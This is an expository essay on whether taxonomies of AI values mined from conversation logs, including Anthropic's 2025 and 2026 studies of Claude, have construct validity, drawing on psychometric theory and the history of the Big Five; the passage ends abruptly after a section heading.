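# Can taxonomies of AI values mined from conversation logs have construct validity?

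## What it takes for a list of values to measure something

People ask AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude for advice on work, money and family, and the replies often contain judgements about what is good or important. Researchers have used language models to read large logs of these conversations and name the values in each reply, to find out which judgements recur. Anthropic has published two such studies, *Values in the Wild* by Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) and a successor in 2026. Researchers then sort the named values into a taxonomy, a list arranged in groups and groups of groups, and sometimes reduce them to a few numerical dimensions. Whether such categories measure anything about the AI system is a question of construct validity, which psychologists have debated since the 1950s in their work on intelligence and personality tests.

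A user with job offers from a hospital and a start-up asks a model which to accept. The model compares pay, hours and prospects, asks which offer she would regret turning down, and ends by saying that only she can weigh these things. The labeller (the person or language model that assigns value labels to the conversation) writes "personal agency".

### Three claims in one label

Those two words could be read as any of three claims. The expression claim is that a reader finds in this reply, stated or shown, the consideration that people should run their own lives. Such a consideration, when found in a reply, is an expressed value. The disposition claim is that this model tends to leave decisions with users when those decisions are theirs to make. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The mechanism claim is that something inside the model produces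 this tendency.

One careful reading can more or less settle the expression claim. Testing the disposition claim takes many replies in varied conditions, including awkward ones, such as when the user begs to be told what to do or one of the offers is plainly a scam. One claim can also be true while another is false. A company that builds a product on the model might instruct it to respect customers' choices, and a model with no such tendency of its own would then give the same reply. Or the tendency might be real but have no single thing behind it, only separate habits of listing options, avoiding firm recommendations and closing politely, which together look like respect for agency.

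In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as extraversion or honesty, that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from indicators. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in their test performance. They added that each construct comes with statements that a person who has the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some probability. "Personal agency", read as a trait of a model, needs statements like these to be more than praise.

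A measurement's reliability is its consistency across repeats, raters or halves of the material. Its construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. A labeller that wrote "personal agency" whenever a reply contained "up to you" would be perfectly reliable but have poor construct validity, because it would credit the value even to a reply about a trivial choice, such as which side of the bread to butter.

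### Three accounts of validity

What sort of evidence would do? The founding papers disagree, and a mined taxonomy could pass on one account and fail on another.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws, which they called a nomological network. These laws connect constructs to each other or to things people can observe, and at least some must involve observables. For example, they imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if someone interprets X as a measure of proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that X might measure academic ambition. Cronbach and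 Meehl therefore add more imaginary results, in which X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. If X measured ambition, it should have correlated with those last two, so that explanation is ruled out.

A network for personal agency might predict that high-scoring models will help users carry out plans the models advised against, and that scores won't rise merely because replies get longer. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the data alone can't show which. Cronbach and Meehl also noted that people must accept the same network before they can agree on whether a test is valid. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince one of them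 and not the other. "Agency" is especially ambiguous because it can mean a user's right to decide or a user's power to get things done. A model that takes over a tedious job helps the user get things done but has no effect on their right to decide.

Samuel Messick shifted the emphasis from the construct to what people do with the score. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support each interpretation of a score and each action taken on it. This is less of a break than it may seem, since Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates a principle for making inferences rather than a test. Messick used "score" broadly, for any coding of observed regularities, including verbal summaries, and for attributes of objects and institutions as well as persons. A value label on a chatbot's reply fits that definition.

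Messick named two threats to construct validity. An assessment can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and measure something outside it, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. Value labels can fail in both ways. A labeller that looks for stated values will miss those a model shows through what it omits, and a labeller that overuses "empowerment" will apply it to responses that don't express that value. Messick listed six kinds of evidence for validity: coverage of the domain, the processes behind the responses, the fit between the scoring and the structure of the construct, generality across groups and settings, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the score. He did not require all six in every case, but anyone who omits one needs to argue that the rest are sufficient.

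Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations with other attributes do not make a test valid, and research should instead study how the attribute affects the score. Each condition either holds or fails, which leaves little room for degrees of validity.

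Suppose researchers count "personal agency" labels for forty models without looking inside any of them, and the counts predict which models leave decisions to users in a separate set of staged tasks, regardless of reply length. On the network account, this is real support for the labels' validity, though such support is always provisional. For Messick, the answer would depend on how the counts are used. The evidence might justify telling customers how a model usually talks but fall well short of justifying the model's use as an unsupervised careers adviser. Borsboom and colleagues would have to leave the question open, because a correlation between labels and choices does not establish that one attribute exists and causes both.

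In the reverse case, engineers find an internal feature of one model, and turning it up raises the count of "personal agency" labels, but the count predicts nothing else that anyone has tried. On the causal account, the labels could count as a valid measure of whatever that feature is, whether or not it deserves the name "agency". On the network account, there would be almost no evidence that the labels are valid.

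The expression claim is easier to support on all three accounts, because the attribute belongs to the text. If rewriting a reply so that it no longer leaves the choice to the user makes the label disappear, the causal condition seems to be met. Much of the dispute over mined taxonomies arises because people use this evidence about the text to support claims about the model.

For language models, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares the same accounts and favors Cronbach and Meehl's. It argues that the causal account requires a commitment to the real existence of constructs that is hard to defend for such systems, and that Messick's approach offers too little guidance on how to build a theory of a complex construct. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning. For values, choosing Cronbach and Meehl's account leaves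 the mechanism claim unresolved, and someone would want to know about the mechanism before trusting a model in conditions that no log contains.

### Two values, two methods

Whichever account one prefers, some of the evidence will be correlations. Campbell and Fiske worked out how to interpret them in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They pointed out that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of one construct, and discriminant validity is separation between measures of different constructs. To see both, a researcher has to measure more than one trait by more than one method and put all the correlations in a single table.

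In this invented example, researchers score forty models on personal agency and honesty, once by counting a labeller's tags in ordinary conversations and once by recording what the models do in staged tasks. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Agency, labels | Honesty, labels | Agency, tasks | Honesty, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, labels | (.90) | | | |
| Honesty, labels | .70 | (.88) | | |
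| Agency, tasks | .55 | .25 | (.80) | |
| Honesty, tasks | .20 | .50 | .15 | (.78) |

When the same value is measured in two ways, the correlations are .55 for agency and .50 for honesty. Both are well above zero, as convergent validity requires. They are also higher than the correlations of .25 and .20 between different values measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske thought this second requirement so weak that they apologised for stating it, but they reported that published tests often failed it. Next, a measure should correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait that shares its method. The labels fail this test because agency labels and honesty labels correlate at .70, higher than either value correlates with itself across methods, so something in the labelling adds to both scores. Perhaps the labeller gives long, warm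 replies every approving tag it has. Campbell and Fiske's remaining test, that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.

Real tables have looked worse than this. Campbell and Fiske reprinted results from 1934 in which Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's character with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy scores on the association test. In a later study of attitudes to authority, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at .64 in interviews, which on its own would have looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But interview and checklist scores for attitude to the boss correlated at −.10.

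The table also changes how we should interpret agreement between labellers. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between maximally similar methods and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. Two language models that learned from much the same text and work from the same instructions are rather similar methods, so their agreement is useful evidence, but closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. A taxonomy based on one labeller's reading of one log fills only the part of the table where all the measurements share a method, which is where courtesy and honesty looked nearly the same.

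### From many words to a few dimensions

With hundreds or thousands of labels, nobody can inspect every pair. Dimension reduction is the name for statistical methods that summarise many correlated variables by a few. Four labels are enough to show how it works. Suppose a labeller has gone through a large set of replies, and the correlations between the labels, across replies, come out like this (again, invented):

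| | autonomy | choice | warmth | comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autonomy | 1 | .6 | .1 | .1 |
| choice | .6 | 1 | .1 | .1 |
| warmth | .1 | .1 | 1 | .6 |
| comfort | .1 | .1 | .6 | 1 |

The two groups are easy to see. Principal component analysis, the most common method, finds them by looking for weighted sums of the labels that account for as much of the variation as possible. If each label is scaled to have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the four together have a variance of 4. The best single sum weights all four equally and accounts for 1 + .6 + .1 + .1 = 1.8 of the 4, or 45 per cent. This sum measures how much value talk a reply contains. The next best adds autonomy and choice and subtracts warmth and comfort. It accounts for 1 + .6 − .1 − .1 = 1.4, or another 35 per cent, which brings the total for the two sums to 80 per cent.

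That subtraction is a value axis, a dimension running between two groups of value labels, computed from which labels occur together. An analyst could read it as evidence that models must trade respect for autonomy against warmth. The analyst could also rotate the two dimensions by 45 degrees and get two separate scales, one for autonomy and choice and the other for warmth and comfort, which together still account for exactly 80 per cent of the variation. The correlations are the same either way, so they do not favour either reading. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that which set of factors seems most useful depends partly on the analyst's preferences.

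Factor analysis, a close relative, goes beyond weighted sums by assuming that unobserved variables, plus noise, generate the scores. It reproduces every number in the table if each pair of labels has one hidden factor, each label correlates at about .77 with its factor (.77 times .77 is roughly .6), and the two factors correlate at .17. But the analysis assumes that the factors exist, and at least three different processes would produce the same table. The model might have two tendencies. The labeller might treat "autonomy" and "choice" as near-synonyms and tend to write down both or neither, and likewise "warmth" and "comfort". Or some users might want help with decisions, some consolation, and a few both. The rows in such data are replies, and a dimension along which one model's replies differ need not be one along which models differ.

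Something like this has already happened with AI capabilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns fitted factor models to many language models' scores on a collection of tests. The dominant factor, which a psychologist might call general ability, appeared to be largely a proxy for model size. Kearns could see this because model size is recorded and can be included in the analysis as a separate variable. Value labels might similarly reflect the topic of the conversation or the labeller's vocabulary, so researchers have to measure or vary those separately too.

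Naming a factor implies a prediction about cases nobody has tried yet. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an investigator who finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities tests correlate, and decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a block-design puzzle, with instructions given in mime, turns out to depend heavily on the same factor, which counts against the verbal theory. They added that an investigator who only lists the tests that belong to the factor is not using a construct. Similarly, a researcher who groups "autonomy" with "choice" has only made a list, but one who calls the group "respect for agency" and ascribes it to Claude is predicting what Claude will do when those words are absent.

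There are three main positions on how far that prediction can go. The first is that the categories reflect real tendencies of the model, much as many psychologists think the Big Five, five broad personality dimensions drawn from dictionary words, reflect real tendencies of people. The second is that the categories reflect the meanings of words, so labels cluster because labellers use them in similar ways, whatever the model is disposed to do. The third and most cautious is that the categories can be a sound record of what the model expressed in the sampled conversations, and that nobody should yet claim more for them.

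## How values were extracted from Claude's conversations

Most of the evidence that these positions dispute comes from Anthropic's two studies. In the 2025 study, a language model read Claude's conversations and named the values in its own words. In the 2026 study, a newer model used a fixed list made from those names and marked each value present or absent. People and models made choices at nearly every step of both studies, and some of those choices determined what form the categories could take before any data was collected.

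### Which conversations counted

Huang and colleagues started from a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people with free or Pro accounts had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91 per cent of them. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes the tool that made this possible. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what its topic is, then software groups similar answers, and analysts see only the groups. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew, it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. This test did not measure how well the approach recovers values.

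To protect privacy, the tool discards anything that appears in only one or a few conversations, so a value that Claude expressed once that week could not enter the taxonomy. Analysts also saw totals instead of individual records, so they could normally cross-tabulate only two attributes at a time, such as Claude's values with tasks, or Claude's values with users' values.

To select conversations in which values could make a difference, Huang and colleagues had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate each one on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. Asking for the capital of France is purely objective, and debugging a function is mostly objective because the result has to work. Designing an application is mostly subjective, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian is purely subjective. They kept the two subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 per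 cent of the sample. Human reviewers checked the filter on 90 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and agreed with it about 98 per cent of the time on whether a conversation was subjective or objective.

Where to draw that line is debatable. The researchers gave Haiku a question about the symptoms of diabetes as one example of a mostly objective request. But a reply can be blunt or gentle, and it can urge the user to see a doctor or leave that decision to them. The taxonomy leaves out any values that such replies express.

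### From a reply to a label

Huang and colleagues define a value in two slightly different ways. Early in the paper, it is any normative consideration (one about what is good or what ought to happen) that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. In the methods section, it is a consideration that guides how the model reasons about or settles on a reply. The first definition fits the expression claim, but the second, read literally, belongs to the mechanism claim, which no transcript can settle. They also write that they judge values from observable patterns and make no claims about the model's intrinsic properties, so it seems fair to hold them to the first definition.

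Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the conversations. The researchers told it to look for places where the AI endorsed the user's values and helped achieve them, promoted values through its own choices and framing, raised considerations that the user had not mentioned, or redirected a request. It then wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and either listed the values, each in one to four words, or wrote "none". It had no preset list of values to choose from, and it wrote its labels in English even when the conversation was in another language.

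Under these instructions, helping someone pursue a value counts as expressing it. When a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" is a reasonable label, and Huang and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether the value is Claude's. They point out that Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with, so its willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance. That is a fair point, but being willing to write prayers for people who want them is different from being devout, and the label doesn't distinguish the two.

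The paper includes a few worked examples from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. In one, a user who sells artificial products asks for a shorter title for a fake pudding cake, and the chatbot supplies one. The filter classed the exchange as subjective, and the labeller identified helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as values in it. Huang and colleagues also wrote stricter instructions, which count only values the AI states outright and ignore the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. These instructions produced "none" for the same conversation.

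Using the main instructions, the labeller gave Claude an average of four labels per conversation and answered "none" only 1.4 per cent of the time. Human reviewers accepted its labels in 98.8 per cent of a small sample. For users, the researchers counted only explicitly stated values, to respect people's privacy, and the labeller found no values in 54.9 per cent of conversations. Claude therefore appears to express far more values than its users, at least partly because the labeller applied different rules to each.

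### The commonest labels

Five labels were much more common than the rest. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of the subjective conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9, "transparency" in 17.4, "clarity" in 16.6 and "thoroughness" in 14.3. The next, "efficiency", appeared in only 6.6. The top five account for about 95 of the roughly 400 label mentions per hundred conversations, or nearly a quarter. Three-quarters of the 3,307 distinct labels each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time. These rare labels include "architectural clarity" and "filial piety". They also include a few undesirable ones, such as "dominance" and "amorality", which led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

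An assistant that companies sell as helpful and professional will presumably sound that way, and the human reviewers had trouble deciding when a reply went beyond that baseline. Huang and colleagues considered removing the baseline values but kept them, on the grounds that they make up a substantial part of what Claude expresses. That choice is defensible, but the ranking depends on it. Under the stricter instructions, the prominent labels were "intellectual honesty" (2.6 per cent), "harm prevention" (0.9 per cent) and "epistemic humility" (0.8 per cent), rather than helpfulness and professionalism.

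The common labels were also the steadiest across tasks, which the researchers take as a sign of values that hold across situations. They measured steadiness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) divided by the mean. Even "transparency", the steadiest label, had a coefficient of 1.23, so the standard deviation of its rate across tasks was larger than its average rate.

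### Sorting 3,307 labels

To turn the labels into a taxonomy, Huang and colleagues first converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They then grouped the labels into neighbourhoods by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centre points among the labels, assigns each label to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed broader categories for the neighbourhoods and merged duplicates. The procedure then assigned every label to a parent category and generated new category names and descriptions to match the contents. Huang and colleagues repeated the whole process on the new categories to produce the next level up.

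The researchers decided in advance on four levels, counting the labels themselves, with five categories at the top. A formula set target sizes for the two middle levels so that each level would be the same fraction of the one below. With 3,307 labels at the bottom and 5 categories at the top, that fraction is the cube root of 5/3,307, or about 0.115, which gives targets of roughly 380 and 44. The actual counts were 266 and 26, presumably because merging duplicates removed some clusters. The researchers then reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that seemed unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

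The five top categories, with their shares of all value mentions, are practical (31.4 per cent), epistemic, meaning to do with knowledge (22.2), social (21.4), protective (13.9) and personal (11.1). Only the shares are a result, because the user of the procedure sets the number of categories.

Huang and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with two established lists of human values, by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, and found an equivalent for every value on both lists. Schwartz's "stimulation", for instance, corresponds to a cluster about intellectual curiosity and another about playfulness. This is some evidence of coverage, though a list of 3,307 labels would very likely contain matches for a few dozen common human values anyway.

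What the clustering left out matters more, I would say, than any of its settings.

The 2025 taxonomy groups labels by their wording, not by which ones occurred in the same conversations. Two similarly worded labels can share a group even if Claude never expresses both to the same user, and two that nearly always appear together can end up far apart. The taxonomy therefore shows which labels have similar wording and how often they occurred.

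### When is a value tied to a task?

Conversations come back in when Huang and colleagues ask which values go with which tasks. Raw counts would mislead, because "helpfulness" is common everywhere. They compared each count with the one to expect if value and task were unrelated, using a statistic called the adjusted Pearson residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

Here O is the observed count, E the expected count, p₁ the value's share of all mentions and p₂ the task's share.

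Suppose there are 10,000 mentions of values. One value accounts for 200 of them and one task for 500, and the two occur together 40 times. The task has 5 per cent of all mentions, so if the value and the task were unrelated, it should also have about 5 per cent of the value's mentions. The expected count is therefore E = 200 × 500 / 10,000 = 10, and the residual is (40 − 10) / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 30 / 3.05 ≈ 9.8.

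Without any real connection, a residual falls outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. With 3,307 values to check, that standard is too lax, because chance alone would produce about 165 apparent discoveries. The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the one-in-twenty allowance by the number of comparisons. This raised the threshold to 4.33, which the invented value easily passes.

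In the real data, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were associated with relationship advice, and "human agency" with discussions of technology ethics. Many of the residuals are very large, such as 271.38 for the pairing of "efficiency" in users' messages with "efficiency" in Claude's replies. When users expressed a value, Claude mirrored it in about 20 per cent of supportive replies, but in only 1.2 per cent of replies that strongly resisted the user.

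Residuals are better for detecting a connection than for measuring its strength, because they grow with the amount of data. With ten times as much data and the same proportions, the invented example would have 400 co-occurrences against 100 expected. The value would still be four times as common as expected, but the residual would rise from 9.8 to about 31. Huang and colleagues nevertheless use residuals to compare strength, for example when they rank the link between "historical accuracy" and controversial history (24.55) above the link between "creative collaboration" and science fiction (20.73). Some of that gap may come from how common the labels and tasks are.

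The connection may also reflect the labeller's habits rather than Claude's. Claude may well attend to boundaries when people ask about relationships, but a labeller that has just read a conversation about a difficult boyfriend is also likely to use relationship terms. The residual would be large in either case.

### From labels to axes

The 2025 design made it hard to compare models because people use different models for different work. The most common task for Claude 3 Opus, at 17.2 per cent, was writing academic papers and other scholarly content, which likely helps explain why "academic rigor" ranked higher for Opus than for the other Claude models. Huang and colleagues could match little more than a couple of broad tasks across models.

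To make such comparisons properly, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, first merged labels with similar meanings by hand, which cut the 3,307 to 339. It then sampled 309,815 subjective conversations in equal shares from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. The conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Equal shares help with comparisons but make the sample unlike Claude's actual traffic, since the twentieth most common language counts for as much as the first.

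Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, labelled the conversations for all three. The team reviewed labels manually and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias between languages.

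A fixed list makes conversations easier to compare, because the labeller can no longer call the same value "candour" in one conversation and "frankness" in another. But the list came from the values Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified in replies from early 2025, so if Opus 4.7 expresses a value that earlier models did not, the list has no label for it.

Anthropic then controlled for task, topic and user values, to separate differences in what Claude expressed from differences in what people asked about. The usual method is to estimate how often a value would appear given those three things, then analyse only departures from that estimate. If Claude shows warmth in 70 per cent of conversations about bereavement and 10 per cent of those about tax, a warm reply about tax departs further from the estimate than a warm reply about bereavement. The controls depend on how accurately the labeller reads tasks,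 topics and users. Anthropic's post does not list reply length as a control, although a longer reply gives a labeller more text in which to find values.

Anthropic then applied dimensionality reduction to the labels and kept four value axes, which together capture 15 per cent of the variation left after the controls. The axes are based on which values occur together, unlike the 2025 groups. The labels that contribute most to each end of each axis are as follows.

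| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
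| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

The lists of labels overlap more than the names imply. "Accommodation" and "respect for preferences" are associated with both Deference and Brevity, and "transparency" with both Rigor and Candor. Three of the four leading labels at the Brevity end are about doing what the user wants. Someone could reasonably have named that end "Compliance", and a model that leaned that way would then have seemed servile instead of concise.

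As in the invented four-label table earlier, the two ends of a computed axis need not be opposed, even when they are joined by "vs." Anthropic describes the axes in general as trade-offs, where more of one end tends to come with less of the other. The Decoder reports that this holds for Deference and Caution and for Warmth and Rigor, but that Depth and Brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could Candor and Execution.

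Anthropic profiled a model by averaging the positions of that model's conversations on each axis. It expressed each average in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Model | Deference vs. Caution | Warmth vs. Rigor | Depth vs. Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards Deference | 0.17 towards Warmth | 0.14 towards Brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards Deference | 0.10 towards Rigor | 0.08 towards Brevity |
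| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards Caution | about 0.07 towards Rigor (implied) | 0.23 towards Depth |

On the remaining axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards Candor and Opus 4.6 towards Execution. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations. Languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor, with Hindi and Arabic closest to Warmth and English and Russian closest to Rigor.

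The table's figure for Opus 4.7 is implied by those for the other two models. The three models supplied equal numbers of conversations, so their distances from the overall mean should cancel out, as they do on the other two axes to within rounding. With Sonnet 4.6 at 0.17 towards Warmth and Opus 4.6 at 0.10 towards Rigor, Opus 4.7 should sit at about 0.07 towards Rigor. Yet Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards Rigor. Perhaps the text reflects particular behaviours more than the average. Whenever the labeller marked a value as present, it also wrote a short description of how Claude had expressed it. The descriptions typical of Opus 4.7 include pushing back on false assumptions and giving candid critiques, which a reader would call rigorous.

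The 2026 study's disclaimer about the word "value" is much like the 2025 one. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the word refers to values "reflected by Claude's behaviour and outputs" and does not imply that Claude holds them intrinsically. But Anthropic also presents the axes as a simple way to summarise a model's behavioural tendencies, and suggests measuring models on them before release to catch unexpected shifts. This proposed use relies on the disposition claim, even though the disclaimer rules out the mechanism claim.

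### Who chose what

The table below lists the decisions a person or a model made that could have changed the categories, each with an alternative that a reasonable researcher might have preferred.

| Step | Who decided | Decision | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2025 | Researchers | One week of free and Pro accounts | Several months, or business customers too |
| Filtering | Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the researchers' scale | Drop objective conversations | Keep factual questions with personal stakes |
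| Defining a value | Researchers | Count implied values and ordinary good service | Count only stated values |
| Naming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Free choice of short English labels | Labels in the user's language |
| Removing rare items | Researchers, for privacy | Discard what only a few conversations contain | A lower cut-off on logs that users have agreed to share |
| Grouping | Researchers and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four levels, five top groups, similarity of wording | Another number of groups, or grouping by co-occurrence |
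| Editing | Researchers | Rewrite unclear or inaccurate names | Have outsiders name the groups without seeing the drafts |
| Merging, 2026 | Researchers | 339 values | A stricter or looser merger |
| Sampling, 2026 | Researchers | Equal shares by model and language | Shares that match real traffic |
| Labelling | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Present or absent | Degrees of expression, or another company's model |
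| Controlling | Researchers | Task, topic and user values | Add reply length |
| Reducing | Researchers | Four named axes | More axes, a rotation, or other names |

The merger deserves suspicion because the choice of which words to merge partly determines which axes appear. Near-synonyms tend to occur together, so leaving them unmerged can be enough to produce a group. Anthropic's list keeps "honesty" separate from "intellectual honesty", and both are among the strongest contributors to the Candor end. In the four-label example, merging "autonomy" with "choice" and "warmth" with "comfort" would leave two nearly unrelated labels and no groups.

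Early choices also affect later work. The 2025 list of 3,307 values supplied the vocabulary for the 2026 work and for a comparison of twelve frontier models from several companies, which Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog. Instead of using conversation logs, the researchers gave the models scenarios that forced a trade-off between two of the values and measured how much the models disagreed. The comparison extends the vocabulary to models that were not used to produce it. However, agreement among studies that share a word list supports the list less strongly than it would if each study had developed its own.

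Outsiders can check some of these decisions but not others. Huang and colleagues released the taxonomy and the frequency of each value, so anyone can regroup the labels with a different embedding or ask for eight top categories instead of five. Relabelling the replies would require the conversations, which Anthropic doesn't share for privacy reasons. The nearest substitute is a public collection such as WildChat, on which a researcher could run the whole procedure with a different company's model as the labeller and see which categories recur.

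## The case that the categories track real tendencies

Many of the decisions behind the AI value categories were judgement calls, but so were many of those behind the Big Five, which psychologists still came to take seriously as a description of how people differ. Researchers took words from a dictionary, sorted them by rough methods with very little theory, and learned something about people as well as about words. They may likewise learn about Claude's real tendencies from the words a labeller applies to it.

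### From a dictionary to five factors

The project began from the lexical hypothesis, the claim that communities develop words for the differences between people that matter to them. People have to decide whom to hire, marry or lend money to, so they coin words for differences such as whether someone keeps promises, and they keep using the words that help. Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, names the Victorian scientist Francis Galton as perhaps the first to state the idea, and among the first to use a dictionary to estimate how many such words English has.

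Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, reason that an attribute with many near-synonyms is probably an important one. They also see a practical advantage in studying words, because a language has only so many for describing people. Psychologists can invent questionnaire items without limit, so nobody can tell whether a given set is a fair sample.

In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged Webster's dictionary and listed 17,953 words that describe people. According to *Big-Five Model* (Johnson, 2017), they set aside 4,541 words for passing states, such as "scared", 5,226 for social evaluations, such as "fascinating", and 3,682 for physical features, talents and anything obscure. That left 4,504 words for what they took to be stable traits, such as "sociable".

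Raymond Cattell shortened this list in the 1940s by methods that few people would defend today. He and a student of literature sorted the words by eye into about 160 groups of synonyms, most of them paired with opposites. He added groups for intelligence, special abilities, interests and psychiatric terms, bringing the total to 171. Acquaintances of 100 adults then rated those adults on every group. His team calculated the correlations on adding machines, spread the table over a gymnasium floor and searched it for large numbers. Cattell merged some groups, dropped or added others after considering their contents, and eventually reached 35 variables, in which he found 12 factors.

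Other researchers who analysed Cattell's variables kept finding five factors. Donald Fiske did so in 1949 with 22 of the variables. Tupes and Christal (1961), in *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings*, compared eight samples for the US Air Force and found the same five factors in all of them. Some of the raters were psychiatrists and some had no training, and they had known the people they rated for between three days and more than a year. But as *Revisiting Tupes and Christal (1961)* (2023) points out, every sample used at least 22 of Cattell's 35 scales, so the agreement could not show that a different set of words would give the same result.

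Warren Norman had reproduced the five factors with students in 1963, but he suspected that they were a by-product of Cattell's selection and that a fairer sample of English would reveal more factors. So his team extracted 18,125 terms from the dictionary and identified about 2,800 as stable traits. Norman then dropped those that students had trouble understanding and sorted the remaining 1,431 into 75 categories. Lewis Goldberg later had students rate themselves on Norman's words, and the 75 category scores produced the familiar five factors. Goldberg published the full analyses in 1990. Lexical researchers usually call the factors extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect.

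This history is persuasive because so many of the investigators expected or wanted a different answer. Norman expected more than five factors. John Digman believed for years that there were at least ten, until he prepared some classic datasets for a class in 1978 and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables. He also found that results from different studies matched closely when he extracted five factors, but didn't correspond when he extracted six or more. Goldberg preferred a colleague's three-factor model, which he thought beautiful, and called the five-factor structure an "aesthetic nightmare".

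### What the five factors achieved

A recurring structure could still exist only in the raters' minds. To show that it described the people being rated, psychologists needed agreement between observers about particular individuals and evidence from outcomes measured by other means.

Fiske's five factors had already appeared in self-ratings, ratings by peers and ratings by trained observers. Later research showed that people's ratings of themselves correlate moderately with their friends' and spouses' ratings of them, that adults largely keep their rank order on the five traits over years, and that the scores predict outcomes such as job performance and health. The predictions are useful but far from exact. Goldberg reports an early example from Smith (1967), who found that a factor much like conscientiousness correlated .43 with college grades, which means it accounted for about 18 per cent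 of the variation in grades. Smith later found that schoolchildren were more likely to smoke if their classmates rated them low on this factor and on agreeableness, or high on extraversion, although knowing who smoked may have influenced the classmates' ratings.

In the 1960s and 1970s, critics argued that trait descriptions mostly reflect the biases and stereotypes of whoever gives them. Saucier and Srivastava (2012), in *What Makes a Good Structural Model of Personality?*, judge that the evidence went against the strong version of this view, but they don't conclude that traits are things inside people. They discuss the psychologist Mollaret's comparison with cars. Reliability matters to buyers, and some cars are more reliable than others, but reliability isn't a part of the car as the engine is. On this view, a trait word can be true of someone even though no single mechanism corresponds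 to it.

The lexical approach to personality is a helpful precedent for the disposition claim about an AI system, but it is of almost no use for the mechanism claim. Saucier and Goldberg say explicitly that personality words refer to observable characteristics rather than underlying causes, and that the approach does not assume in advance that these characteristics are stable. Researchers had to follow people over time to find that they were.

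### The same method applied to values

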